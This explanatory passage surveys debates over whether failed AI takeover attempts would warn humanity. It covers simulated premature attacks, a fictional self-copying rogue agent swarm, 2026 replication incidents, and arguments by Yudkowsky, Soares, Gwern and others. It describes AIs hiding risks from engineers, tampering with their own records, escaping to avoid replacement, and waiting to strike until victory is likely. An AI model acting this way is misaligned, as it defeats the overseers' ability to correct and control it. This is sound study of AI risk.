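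Rivalry could also produce a warning that misleads people. In titotal's example, an AI with the kamikaze growth rates waits until year three, then gets a rival to carry out an attack that kills a few hundred or a few thousand people. Frightened governments slow the arrival of new AIs, so *N* grows only 1.2-fold a year. The scheme also halves the plotter's chance of success, to about 0.2%, but by year 13 that chance reaches 2%, twice the chance an immediate attack would have had.

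If the slowdown came in year six instead, there would already be too many rivals, and the AI would have done better to attack at the start. When the scheme works, people notice the attack, blame AI and restrict it, but they keep the AIs that seem safe, including the one that arranged the attack.

### The most overconfident AI moves first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* is named after a video-game player in a well-known clip, who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed. titotal thinks that, similarly, if AIs were all plotting separately, the first to attack would be whichever most underestimated the task.

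He simulated 1,000 such AIs. Each needs ten years of preparation to reach its target, such as an 80% chance of victory, but has to guess how long that will take. The guesses follow a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds lie between eight and twelve years. Over many runs, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to ten.

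The average guess is exactly right, but the timing of the first attack depends on the lowest guess. A guess of 3.8 years or less is at least 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, which happens about once in 1,000 draws, so a group of 1,000 AIs will typically include about one. If the standard deviation were half a year instead of two years, the first attack would come at about 8.5 years rather than 3.8. titotal defends the two-year figure by noting that people's forecasts on similar questions vary more than that.

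Smaller groups contain fewer extreme guesses. With ten AIs, the most likely time for the first attack moves to 7.5 years, though it still almost always comes too early. With three AIs, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them guess ten years or more, in which case the first attack is fully prepared. titotal gave the same odds that the first of three would attack at least four years early, but his stated assumptions imply a chance of only about 7%.

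He did not model how likely an early attack is to fail. If an AI's chance of victory doubles each year and reaches 80% in year ten, as in his earlier model, an attack at 3.8 years would have about a 1% chance of success, and one at 7.5 years would have a 14% chance. So with ten plotting AIs, the first attack would come later than with a thousand and would be far more likely to succeed.

The guesses also have to be independent. A thousand agents running on one model might all make nearly the same guess, and would then behave more like a single AI than a thousand separate ones.

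In a second simulation, developers release AIs one after another over five years. As the models improve, the preparation an AI actually needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the AIs' guesses about it falls from three years to one. Over 10,000 runs, the median time of the first attack was 1.7 years, and the median attack came 7.6 years too soon. An early AI's attack alerted people before the better AIs were released.

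titotal did find a case in which the best AIs win. He spread the releases over 50 years, while the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one and the standard deviation fell from ten years to 0.1. An early AI that was 30 years too optimistic would still plan to attack only in year 70, whereas the last AI would be ready in year 51. But when he cut the initial preparation time from 100 years to 70, the same optimistic AI would attack in year 40, and the warning came back. So a prepared AI can strike first if capabilities improve quickly and early errors aren't too large. He thinks this unlikely, and adds that people would at least have decades to uncover the plots.

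titotal expects AIs to be brilliant at some things and hopeless at others, like the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. One reader replied that companies will want AIs that are good at strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations, and that a takeover requires much the same skills. Training for those jobs would tend to remove the flaws that make an attack fail.

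On LessWrong, another discussion site, a critic of *The bullseye framework* objected that a premature attack needs an AI smart enough to want power but too dumb to realise that it will lose. The critic doubted that this range exists for AIs built on language models, which already know how such stories go. This is a strong objection to the overconfidence argument, but it doesn't apply to the kamikaze argument, in which the AI knows that it will probably lose. That AI needs a different unusual trait, a willingness to risk everything on tiny odds. Either trait could lead to a premature attack even if it were rare. If 1% of a thousand plotting AIs had it, about ten would attack.

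titotal accepts that some AIs might wait until they were 99.999% sure of winning. But he sees no reason to think that every AI would be so cautious, especially since a cautious one might lose to a stronger rival while it waited. He also concedes that in a rapid takeoff, where an AI goes from harmless to unstoppable within weeks, there might be no time for a weaker one to attack and fail. He considers such a jump extremely unlikely, and argues that even if it is possible above some level of capability, AIs below that level might attack first.

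titotal also admits that a feeble first attack could convince people that there is nothing to fear. The AI that most misjudges the difficulty of taking over will probably be bad at it, so the first attack may look laughable. He thinks this would be a problem only if there were few rogue AIs, because people would notice a series of attacks that kept getting stronger.

His first simulation supports him on this point. With 1,000 AIs, about ten would have attacked by year 5.3 and about a hundred by year 7.4, well before the AIs with accurate guesses would attack. With only ten AIs, about three would have attacked by year nine, which would leave people little time to see the pattern.

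### Damage without a plot

A warning could also come from people who overestimate their AI. titotal imagines two groups that each plan to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. One group knows that it needs ten years of testing, but the other believes the hype, attacks after a year and fails. Governments then prepare defences that also stop the first group. He expects smaller crimes to come sooner and more often, because robbing Fort Knox is easier than conquering the world and more people want to do it. These cases would involve people misusing AI, so they would reveal little about what AIs do on their own.

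An AI that shares its users' aims can still kill by mistake. In one of titotal's examples, a military drone mistakes a paintball club for enemy soldiers. In another, a delivery system misreads a smallpox sample as "smell testing" and sends it to a food laboratory, starting a pandemic. He doubts that the public would care whether such deaths came from a glitch or a rebellion, but preventing the drone's mistake would take better perception rather than better alignment.

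In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a hospital network asks an AI to update the software that dispenses medicine. The AI removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. Researchers at the company that built the AI examine its records and discover that it knew about the risk of overdoses and didn't tell the engineers. Without those records, the researchers might have treated the deaths as an ordinary software fault.

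In the scenario, the company responds by withdrawing the AI and raising the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%, and Congress approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. But the company can't rule out that its next model has merely become better at hiding its misalignment, and its leading competitor doesn't slow down.

### How failed attacks could make AI safer

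*The bullseye framework* sorts AIs by whether they want to take over and whether they could. Those that want to but can't belong to what titotal calls the "warning shot" group. He expects that when one of them attacks and fails, people will block the method it used and put more money and researchers into safety. Blocking the method is containment, but the added research could improve alignment, particularly since the failure would provide data on what went wrong.

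He gives an example in which AIs are dangerous by default. At first only one AI in a million is friendly, but only one in a billion could conquer the world, so almost every rebellion fails. Public alarm brings tighter controls and more research, which raise the share of friendly AIs to one in a thousand and then, after another round of rebellions, to one in two. People can then use friendly AIs to design more of them and to guard against the rest.

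In this story, the share of AIs that could take over stays at one in a billion because closer monitoring is assumed to cancel out each gain in capability. If the share instead rose a hundredfold in each of the two rounds, it would reach one in 100,000, and about ten AIs in a population of a million could take over.

One reader objected that if the world survives a weak AI, somebody will build a stronger one. titotal answered that a rogue AI that killed ten million people before anyone stopped it would lead to regulation, research and better security, all of which would make the next takeover harder. If takeovers become harder faster than AI becomes more capable, humanity wins. He would rather alignment research prevented the attacks altogether.

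Another reader doubted that premature attacks should make anyone more or less worried. Suppose an AI attacks with a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to stop it later. If those later AIs are misaligned, one of them will probably take over soon, and a warning helps only if people act extremely quickly. If they are aligned, people hardly need the warning. This argument leaves out the case that titotal considers most likely, in which the later AIs are misaligned but also too weak to win. In the kamikaze model, having more rivals worsens an AI's prospects even if none of them can defeat humanity, in which case people would have time to respond.

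titotal therefore wants people to build defences against weak AIs now and to use each failed attack to win support for drastic safety measures, although using deaths in this way raises ethical problems. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that any such disaster would almost certainly come from a much dumber AI than the one to fear. But it draws the opposite lesson, that people should act on the warnings they already have instead of waiting for a clearer one.

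## A scenario in which uncontrolled agents spread and governments respond

titotal expects failed attacks to alarm people, but he doesn't work out month by month what governments would do next. The forecaster Alvin Ånestrand does, in a piece of fiction. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, follows AI systems that copy themselves from one rented computer to another with no human in charge. He built it on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project in which one American company, OpenBrain, leads the race to superhuman AI with a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on.

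### From one open model to a million agents

In mid-2026, a developer releases a model that anyone can download and that can keep copies of itself running. Some people run it carelessly. Others deliberately release copies with instructions to multiply, often giving them some cryptocurrency to start with. The copies spread before governments can organise, and by November there are about 100,000.

| Goal | Share | Number | Usual origin of the goal |
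|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People who want the income, though some agents earn only to fund more copies |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | Governments |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | All sorts of instructions, including "do whatever you want" |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Malicious or curious people, bypassed safeguards, or retraining that went wrong |

The destructive agents attack power grids, ports and water treatment plants. They hack about as well as human professionals, so most attacks fail. But they also go after targets that human criminals usually leave alone, such as disaster relief, and poorer countries suffer most.

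In February 2027 China steals Agent-2 from OpenBrain, and both superpowers have AI agents carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A cloud company, or one of its employees, notices that Agent-2 is running on its machines and sells access to it instead of telling the authorities. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the older rogue agents. The number of rogue agents reaches about a million by April and 1.7 million by mid-year.

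Ånestrand has explained that the rogue population can't grow beyond a few million because Agent-2 is too large a model. According to Longterm Wiki, METR's analysis of rogue replication also covers agents that could scale to millions of "human-equivalents".

Whether such a population grows depends on how fast agents copy themselves and how fast people shut them down. Suppose that each month the authorities shut down a share *s* of the agents, and every survivor earns enough to start one copy. The population then multiplies by 2(1 − *s*) each month. It grows by 40% if the authorities shut down 30% of the agents, stays level at 50%, and shrinks by 20% at 60%.

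The swarm has to grow almost 1.6-fold a month to go from 100,000 agents to a million in five months, so in this simple model the authorities must be catching only about 21% of the agents each month. If they caught more than 50%, the swarm would die out without anyone learning how to align an AI. Ånestrand assumes they can't, because eliminating every rogue agent would mean shutting down most data centres.

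The authorities also change the mix of agents by going after the most harmful ones first. The survivors will tend to be agents that hide well or that people find useful, so they give a weaker warning. It is less clear whether badly behaved AIs spread faster in general. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a model of competition between cooperative and uncooperative AIs, and its central estimate gives neither side an advantage.

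### How the damage becomes a political response

By the spring of 2027, scams, hacking and cyberwarfare have unsettled the economy, and some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people. Many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue agent. Governments also require cloud companies to check their customers' identities thoroughly. The companies object because they earn a lot from rogue agents. Many agents evade the checks by hacking, stealing identities or paying people to help.

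These measures contain the agents without changing how anyone trains AI. Containment suits the problem, since most of the agents are doing roughly what somebody told them to do. Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore, even when they still send their earnings to the people who launched them. An official who studied the swarm would learn a lot about fraud, stolen models and cloud accounts, but the best evidence about alignment would come from the fraction of the 3% that accidentally became harmful when they retrained themselves.

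In the hopeful part of Ånestrand's scenario, constant crises "create sustained political will for coordination" between countries, but his figures give this little support. In his April 2027, 8% of Americans call AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5% at the same point in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's net approval is −32% instead of −28%, a difference that could easily appear by chance between two polls of 1,000 people.

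These numbers are assumptions, so they aren't evidence of how the public would really react. But they show that even Ånestrand expected a million rogue agents to shift opinion only slightly by that point. Governments in his scenario introduce identity checks anyway, and real governments can act against fraud without most voters thinking about AI.

The swarm wins supporters as well. One person in five comes to think that AIs should have legal rights, and several hundred thousand rogue agents campaign for this alongside a few million people. The swarm also speeds up the race between companies. OpenBrain's competitors get the leaked Agent-2, which puts them only two months behind, and OpenBrain comes under pressure to release its products sooner. The damage brings OpenBrain, the leading developer, new business, because the US Department of Defense hires it to help fight the destructive agents.

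Public anger peaks after an engineered pandemic breaks out in August 2027, but it is partly about lost jobs, and it is unclear whether AI caused the pandemic. Terrorists had been using Agent-2 to develop a pathogen, but the pandemic may instead have come from careless laboratory research.

This kind of doubt could stop governments from agreeing on how to respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Blame would be even harder to assign in Ånestrand's scenario, where governments use rogue agents partly to hide which country an attack came from.

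### The escape that brings the governments together

In this scenario, the US and China begin emergency cooperation only after October 2027, when OpenBrain's most capable AI, Agent-4, realises that the company is about to replace it with a safer one. Agent-4 escapes, copies itself widely and starts building a successor, Agent-5. The two governments respond by jointly developing Consensus-1, an aligned AI far more capable than any human, and by introducing secure hardware that cuts rogue AIs off from computing power. Agent-5 has fewer resources than its opponents but could still do terrible damage, so the two sides negotiate a deal that gives Agent-5 territory in space. The world settles into two politically balanced halves.

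This ending depends on people discovering that Agent-4 is dangerous and that it has escaped, and the presence of a million weaker agents doesn't show them either. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down in one ending of the original *AI 2027*, a story with no such swarm. If Agent-4 had hidden its goals better in Ånestrand's version, the company might never have planned to replace it. The swarm might even have helped it hide, since one more odd customer at a cloud company would hardly stand out.

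The swarm could still have helped by giving governments a head start on containing an AI. By October they have teams that hunt rogue agents, rules for cloud companies and some practice at monitoring computing power. But Ånestrand's summary doesn't connect anything people learned from the swarm to the alignment of Consensus-1. Ånestrand also expects rogue agents to lag a few months behind the best models, because openly available models do. The AIs in the swarm would then be weaker than the one about to escape, which limits what people could learn by studying them.

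A sensible precaution could prevent the swarm altogether. One reader of the scenario suggested in a comment that OpenBrain might ask Agent-2 to check a newly released open model and, if it looked dangerous, lobby for laws against such models. If that worked, there would be no early damage to serve as the intended warning.

### What had happened by late 2026

In Ånestrand's timeline, 100,000 rogue agents are at large by November 2026. By early December, no public report had confirmed a self-sustaining population outside tests. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AIs had already broken into systems and had broken out of their confinement. He classed full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

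ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* lists four conditions an agent must meet to sustain itself, taken from a paper by researchers in Singapore and at Berkeley. The agent must earn money, keep it in an account that only the agent controls, buy its own computing power and copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did none of these things, and they used only machines that somebody else paid for.

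AI agents have replicated themselves in tests under easy conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that agents tested by Palisade Research broke into computers and started working copies of themselves there that could carry on the attack. But The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. The researchers called their projection of how fast copies could multiply an upper limit.

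Anthropic published a study of the same danger in the autumn, and *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) covers it for a general audience. In one experiment, an AI spread through a small network that researchers had made easy to enter. However, Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die* notes that a large model did the spreading and installed a smaller one, so the experiment didn't show that a small model could spread by itself.

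Criminals have come closest to building Ånestrand's money-making agents. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a malicious agent, found by the security company Symantec, that hijacks other people's AI systems and mines cryptocurrency at their expense. Symantec thought the agent's tools suggested it was designed so that each break-in could fund the next. But people built and launched the agent, and Symantec didn't report how many systems it had taken over.

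Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google's investigators found another operation that wrote and launched attacks with no human in the loop. Like the first, it had an operator, who seemed interested in French websites. Both are cases of misuse, as most of Ånestrand's swarm would be.

Agents belonging to AI companies have turned up in unexpected places, but they didn't support themselves. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though nobody has independently confirmed much of it. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents reached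 at least 12 more sites.

The same volunteers later found a group of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that these agents probed a mapping service's protected systems to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent said the activity came from tests of other organisations' models. The volunteers found no sign that the agents had coordinated in real time.

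The volunteers expect that more fleets exist. Since outsiders found these ones, a small self-sustaining population could probably also go unnoticed for a while. A population of 100,000 agents renting computers and defrauding people would be much harder to miss.

So events have lagged behind Ånestrand's timeline on self-sustaining agents, but misalignment has developed faster than in its parent scenario, *AI 2027*. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote that scenario, told Axios that he and his co-authors hadn't expected such "egregious misaligned behavior" so soon. Misbehavior by agents that a company runs may be better for alignment research than the swarm would have been, because the company can study its own records of what the agents did.

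ITWeb argues that the remaining gap is small, since anyone can already buy the means to meet each of the four conditions. That makes the absence of a swarm in 2026 only weak evidence against one in 2027. But an agent would have to meet all four conditions at once and earn more than it spends while people try to shut it down, and neither the tests nor the criminal cases have shown an agent doing this.

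### When the rivals are superhuman

Ånestrand's agents are numerous and mostly weak. The AI Futures Project's scenario of competing companies has only a few AIs, but they become superhuman. It explains more clearly how damage could improve alignment. After NeuroMorph's AI causes the four hospital deaths, the company uses its larger safety budget to get better at detecting deception inside its models. A competitor, Elaris Labs, uses this research to train Elara-3, which turns out to be mostly aligned.

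Rivalry helps to produce the warning in this scenario, because companies rush their AIs to market to win customers and investment. But one AI acting alone caused the deaths by doing its job badly. Elaris was also careful from the start, keeping its AI's reasoning in readable text when the other companies switched to a faster form that people couldn't read. OpenBrain, whose AI is the most dangerous, still uses only 3% of its computing power for safety after the deaths.

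Later, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain researchers suspect Agent-4 of being misaligned, and the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that the human experts can't be sure. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. This is easier than it would be with only one leading company, because the country still has another highly capable AI to use.

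Having several companies build AI makes both an aligned AI and a misaligned one more likely. Suppose each company independently has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI and a 70% chance of building a misaligned one. Going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 30% to 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 70% to 97%. Steven, the scenario's lead author, considers the overall effect uncertain. An aligned AI can count on human support and has nothing to hide, but a misaligned AI can break laws and hurt people without asking permission.

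Rivalry also helps the misaligned AI, Agent-4, to spread. It already has an ally in the leading Chinese AI, and it publishes itself online and offers its help to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains control of weapons in some of them. The two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they make a deal with Elara-3. The deal gives the two AIs three-quarters of space, and people keep the Earth and the remaining quarter. To enforce it, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months.

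Steven says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, found the story a bit too fast and optimistic, but said that similar things happen quite often in the exercises they run. A reader doubted that four deaths would change anything. He guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to shift opinion that much, and that governments would probably choose the wrong policy even then.

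Both stories end with Consensus-1 and a division of space between people and misaligned AIs. This similarity adds little support to either story, because Ånestrand and Steven both started from *AI 2027*. Steven was surprised by how closely his ending resembled one of those in *AI 2027*, and admitted that he had taken Consensus-1 from it.

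## The case that no useful warning would come

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wouldn't count on people discovering that an AI is dangerous while they can still act, as happens in both of these stories. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity won't make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will come from a weaker AI. People may learn little from it about the stronger one. Other sceptics doubt that people would draw the right lesson even from an informative disaster.

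### Why the most dangerous AIs might never fail in public

An AI that wanted power and understood its position would have reason to wait until it expected to win before acting openly. A ship's crew that gets a little angrier every week would wait for the same reason. The sailors know that failed mutineers are punished, so they don't stage small mutinies that would warn the captain.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that damage grows in proportion to ability. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human ancestors didn't travel a tenth of the way to the moon. There may be no stage at which AIs do something unmistakably alarming while they are still weak enough to be harmless.

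Rivalry might still push some AIs to attack too early, as titotal argues, but studying those AIs could mislead developers. Suppose 100 AIs all want power, and ten attack rashly while 90 wait. If developers retrain their AIs until the attacks stop, they may remove only the rashness, which would leave all 100 AIs still wanting power but waiting to attack.

A failed attack may also come too late to be a useful warning if only another AI can stop it. One participant in an online debate put the chance of a failed takeover attempt at 20%, but didn't count attempts that rival AIs stop, on the grounds that people would already have lost meaningful control by then.

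Expecting a warning can be dangerous, because people may take its absence as evidence of safety. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new AI is misaligned. It believes a misaligned AI would have a 90% chance of causing a visible incident within a year, and an aligned one would cause none. After a quiet year, the company lowers its estimate to about 2%. But if a misaligned AI actually had only a 20% chance of causing a visible incident in that time, the estimate should have fallen only to about 17%.

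Even when people see a failure, they may not be able to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with NASA, which lost the crew of Apollo 1 to a fire in 1967. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn silver-plated wire near a leaky coolant line. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When a chatbot misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

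Investigators can reconstruct what AI agents did. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), outside researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack went through about 1,300 very long transcripts and reported that about 700 agents had taken part. But a record of what agents did and how they reasoned doesn't show which part of their training made them willing to attack.

Some people take a more hopeful lesson from aviation. Everyone already wants aircraft to be safe, they point out, so investigating a crash helps mainly by giving engineers a real failure to study and, with luck, reproduce. If AI works the same way, accidents could improve alignment even if the public never hears about them. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that engineers can learn from accidents this way only in a field that is already close to getting things right. They would compare AI companies to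 alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is poisoning them.

### People have to decide what an event means

The complaint that "warning shot" is a circular term comes from the essayist Gwern (2024), whose *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* treats a warning shot as a conclusion people reach about an event, not something they observe. His example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny, made memes of them and set them to music. Microsoft kept patching the chatbot, but Gwern thinks the patches fixed nothing fundamental.

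Gwern expects people to laugh off most early warnings, the way adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because the child is weak and will almost certainly grow up to be a normal person. A weak AI is just as easy to laugh at, but nobody has the same grounds for expecting it to turn out well as it becomes more capable. People also draw opposite conclusions from near misses such as the Cold War's false alarms. Some think the world was lucky, while others think nuclear war was never likely.

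This argument is strongest when an event does no harm. A crash or a wave of fraud would at least convince people that something had gone wrong. They would still have to work out what, and Holly Elmore, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks most of them would misidentify the cause.

She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it decides that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and some of the rest argue about whether those patients should have been on life support.

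Elmore thinks an event can change someone's mind at once, because it happened to her. When she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she concluded that AI more capable than humans would arrive in her lifetime, and within months she had left her job and started PauseAI US. But she already knew enough linguistics and computer science to understand what a talking machine implied. She compares this knowledge to a row of dominoes that she had spent years setting up. Someone without that knowledge might be just as surprised and then forget about it.

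*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* gives a similar account. Its writer had read about AI risk for years and found some of the arguments convincing, but hadn't felt that the danger was real until the agent incidents of 2026. Both accounts involve people who were already interested, so they support the claim that preparation helps but don't show that unprepared people never react. ChatGPT prompted a burst of policy-making among officials with no such background, although little of it lasted.

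Elmore's claim is also hard to test because, whether or not an event moves people, she can attribute the result to how prepared they were. A fair test would have to measure what people understood before the event.

*Preparing for a warning shot* suggests that incidents still matter because governments find it hard to justify acting against a danger that exists only in forecasts, and an incident lets them respond to a failure that has already happened. That makes the politics easier, but officials still need to know which failure they are responding to, and they may not agree on the facts. Another essay, *Warning shots*, observes that political groups now get their information from separate feeds and believe different things about what is happening.

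If preparation accounts for most of the improvement in safety, people might not need a disaster. Another piece titled *Warning shots*, a 2026 post in the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians in the past could usually wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives weren't at risk. An AI that could kill everyone would threaten them too, so they should treat it like a possible war once they understand it. Governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had set one off. A reader objected that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens, though vivid fiction might be enough.

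Opinion shifted in September 2026 without a new disaster. According to *AI 185*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, people were already starting to admit that they thought AI might kill everyone, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic prompted a great many more to do so. That same month, Soares wrote in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that many AI researchers now accepted at least a 10% chance of extinction if companies rush to build superintelligence. But the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier, so nobody can tell how much the resignation would have changed opinion without it.

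### COVID-19 as a practice run

Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, treated the pandemic as a test of how governments respond to a warning. In early 2021 he had advised people worried about AI to do everything they could to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. An obvious target was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious in the laboratory. Few scientists do this work, and Soares thought it had little benefit.

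The COVID-19 pandemic seemed to offer strong reasons to stop risky virus research. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years, and many people suspected that one had caused the pandemic. Yet Soares wrote that by October 2022 he and others had managed "approximately nothing". He expected AI to be much harder, because companies make money from it and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

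Governments also did little after COVID-19 to prepare for the next pandemic. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* puts the excess deaths from COVID-19 at 15 to 35 million and lists cheap precautions that societies have mostly neglected, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater. The US Congress dropped a proposed $30 billion for preparedness from a large spending bill.

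Readers of Soares's post thought he was generalising from one case. One reader in Britain had concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence. Another pointed out that governments had acted strongly on the Y2K computer bug and on asteroids before either did serious damage. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. If governments do badly on an easier problem straight after a disaster, that is a poor sign for how they would handle AI.

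Soares also reached his verdict early. He and Yudkowsky acknowledge that by August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though there had been little international coordination. They think the issue may still have become harder to solve because it is now more political. A five-year delay may be tolerable for virus research, but it could be as bad as no response in AI.

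### A disaster with someone to blame

COVID-19 may be a poor guide because people never agreed on a culprit. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022) prefers to compare an AI disaster with Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that melted down in 1979. Nobody can show that the accident killed anyone, but lc argues that it allowed activists to win regulation so strict that new plants became uneconomic. People treat natural disasters as bad luck, but they look for someone to punish when a company causes a disaster, and big technology companies are already unpopular.

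lc expects that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could blame millions of deaths on one AI company. lc also expects the response to resemble the one to the September 11 attacks, with new agencies, bigger budgets and a war against a country that wasn't responsible. Another participant in the wider debate guessed that if AI unmistakably killed a million people in or near the developed world, nearly all dangerous AI work would have a better than 50% chance of stopping for at least a year.

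These guesses concern an enormous disaster. One reader of lc's post agreed with them but thought small disasters from weaker AIs were more likely and wouldn't have the same effect. lc also doubted that the enormous disaster would happen, because a misaligned AI that could kill millions could probably kill everyone.

Competition between agents weakens lc's argument further, because it spreads the blame. If several hundred agents from 20 companies cause a crash together, each company can truthfully say that its own agents did nothing unusual. The public may blame whichever company is best known, or the banks that used the agents.

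Yudkowsky and Soares accept that misplaced blame can sometimes help. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who wanted to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI accident the same way. That might produce a ban, but it wouldn't help anyone fix the AI.

Rob Bensinger, another sceptic, replied that lc's title was too confident, since a disaster could slow AI down or speed it up. The strictest rules might come first where developers are most careful, which would help reckless developers elsewhere. Governments might also decide that anything so powerful deserves more investment. And the disaster might come six weeks before the end instead of six years, leaving little time to respond.

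His main argument is that a good outcome depends on getting many things right, and a disaster can at best fix one of them, the level of fear. He thinks any large random change will probably make matters worse. Suppose safety depends on ten choices, each with one right option out of ten, and the world currently has five right. If a shock resets a random choice to a random option, it has a 45% chance of spoiling a right choice and only a 5% chance of correcting a wrong one.

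As one reader objected, a warning isn't random, because people learn something about AI from it. If people picked the right option 60% of the time after the warning, the chance of it changing a right choice to a wrong one would fall to 20%, and the chance of it correcting a wrong choice would rise to 30%. So Bensinger's conclusion depends on how much people learn. He expects them to learn little, because they will interpret the warning using the mistaken ideas they already have.

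lc and Bensinger disagree less than the title suggests. Bensinger was most confident that a disaster wouldn't take the world from badly failing at alignment to handling it reasonably well, and lc agreed. Both could therefore be right if governments restricted AI research but nobody learned how to align an AI. The restrictions would still give researchers more time.

### Eight tests for a warning

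The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, has tried to make these predictions more systematic. On 4 August 2026 it published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk: Will society answer the wake-up calls it receives?*, which sets eight tests:

1. **Likely:** the event could plausibly happen, given what people know now.
2. **Timely:** it happens while people can still prevent the larger danger.
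3. **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression on people.
4. **Sudden:** it happens quickly enough that people don't get used to it.
5. **Unexpected:** it surprises people enough to make them question what they believed.
6. **Attributed to AI:** people think AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
7. **Backlash:** it turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more AI.
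8. **Response available:** somebody influential is already arguing for a workable policy.

The fifth test can be consistent with Elmore's advice, even though people who have prepared for an event should find it less surprising. They can be ready to understand the event without expecting it yet. ChatGPT surprised Elmore because she hadn't expected it so soon, and it moved her because she knew what it implied.

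MIRI's examples suggest that whether a cyberattack makes a lasting impression depends less on its technical seriousness than on how much it disrupts daily life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

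Backlash against AI is often a weak point because people would probably still want its help, whether to develop treatments after a pandemic that AI helped to cause or for defence after a cyberattack. MIRI left the eighth test out of its grading because the result depends less on the event than on what people do beforehand. Others have started on that preparation, and *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers in time.

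MIRI also left fully autonomous rogue AI to later work. The table applies all eight tests to three harms that many agents could cause. The grades are this reference's own, not MIRI's.

| Test | Market crash made by trading agents | Slow rise in agent-run fraud | Spreading population of rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Uncertain: simpler programs have contributed to a crash, but firms mostly give AI agents lower-risk work | Pass: criminals already use agents | Uncertain: agents have copied themselves in easy tests, but none is known to support itself |
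| Timely | Pass: it doesn't require highly capable agents | Pass: it has already begun | Uncertain: the best models may already be more dangerous by then |
| Visceral | Uncertain: it depends on whether people lose savings or prices recover within the hour | Fail: victims suffer one at a time | Uncertain: few people would notice until the agents attacked something important |
| Sudden | Pass: it could take minutes | Fail: it builds up over years | Uncertain: growth takes months, but discovery could be abrupt |
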